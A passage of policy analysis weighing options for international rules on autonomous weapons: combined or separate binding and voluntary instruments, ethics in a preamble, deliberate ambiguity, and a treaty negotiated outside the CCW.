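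Delegates tried something like this on the Friday night. One version of the mandate was for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", but it was dropped before morning. Keeping the voluntary part separate makes no difference if Russia objects to any binding rule.

If one treaty contains both binding articles and aspirations, states might come to treat the binding articles as aspirations too, a risk J. H. Jackson warned of in trade agreements. Putting the minimum and the higher standard in separate documents would reduce that risk. States could also agree to report regularly on how far they exceed the minimum, which would give the higher standard some influence without making it binding.

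This is probably the best design for a treaty. Even if the binding part added little to existing law, the treaty would be worth having because it could bind states that never joined Additional Protocol I. But it doesn't solve the problem of getting the military powers to sign.

### Ethics in the preamble

A preamble creates no duties by itself, but courts and lawyers can use it to interpret the articles that follow. Putting ethics there would be a small concession by governments that accept only existing law, and supporters of more human involvement would gain a little.

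They might gain very little, since the Martens Clause in the CCW's preamble has settled little. A sentence about human decisions to kill would be more useful than another general reference to humanity, but the objectors would probably recognise this too. 日本時事新聞 reported that in November the members could not agree even on the introductory part of their final declaration, though the final document does not record who objected or why.

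### Leaving it vague

Deliberate ambiguity has kept the United States and Russia in the talks, and the GGE has used the time to agree on a working definition of autonomous weapons and a list of possible measures. Both would be useful to anyone who later wrote a treaty.

The gap delays a treaty, and in the meantime armies buy weapons and get used to weaker human control. The ICRC described the decisions of the previous Review Conference, in 2021, as "missed opportunities", and made much the same complaint five years later. States could easily postpone again in 2028, because if one state refuses to recommend a treaty, the others can only choose between more talks and no talks.

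Vague wording about the text's legal form is easier to defend than vague wording about what it requires. Negotiators can sensibly write a text before deciding whether it will bind them, but making it binding in 2028 would achieve little if the text left open what a human must do.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want strict rules could write a treaty without the others. States did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008, both times after the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Rauf thinks a similar outcome for autonomous weapons depends on the results of the CCW's work in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority is willing to act if that work fails. Løvold thinks states that are serious about the problem must already look outside the CCW.

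A treaty negotiated without a veto could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, but it would first bind the armies least likely to build such weapons. The Swiss government (2024) argued that no other multilateral forum seemed better placed than the CCW to address the subject. In August 2026 the UN and the ICRC still saw the Review Conference as "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

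A treaty can influence states that stay out by making a weapon disreputable or by persuading manufacturers and allies to avoid it. This may work less well for autonomous weapons than for landmines. Inspectors can recognise and count landmines, but a drone that selects people by itself may differ only in its software from one that a person aims. A government outside the treaty could deny using the forbidden kind, and even its allies might not know whether it was.

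Leaving the CCW before 2028 would also give the military powers an excuse to abandon the work there. Supporters could instead start drafting a treaty outside it now, including the ICRC's two bans, and open it for signature if the GGE fails to recommend a binding protocol. The United States and Russia would know that a veto in Geneva could lead to a stricter treaty elsewhere, though this will only worry them if they expect others to take that treaty seriously.

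Drafting a treaty could also divide the majority, because the 98 states that want a binding instrument or are open to one have not agreed on what it should forbid. Some may want a human to approve every attack on a person, and others may be satisfied with a commander who understands the weapon. Because of the American and Russian vetoes, they have not yet had to choose.
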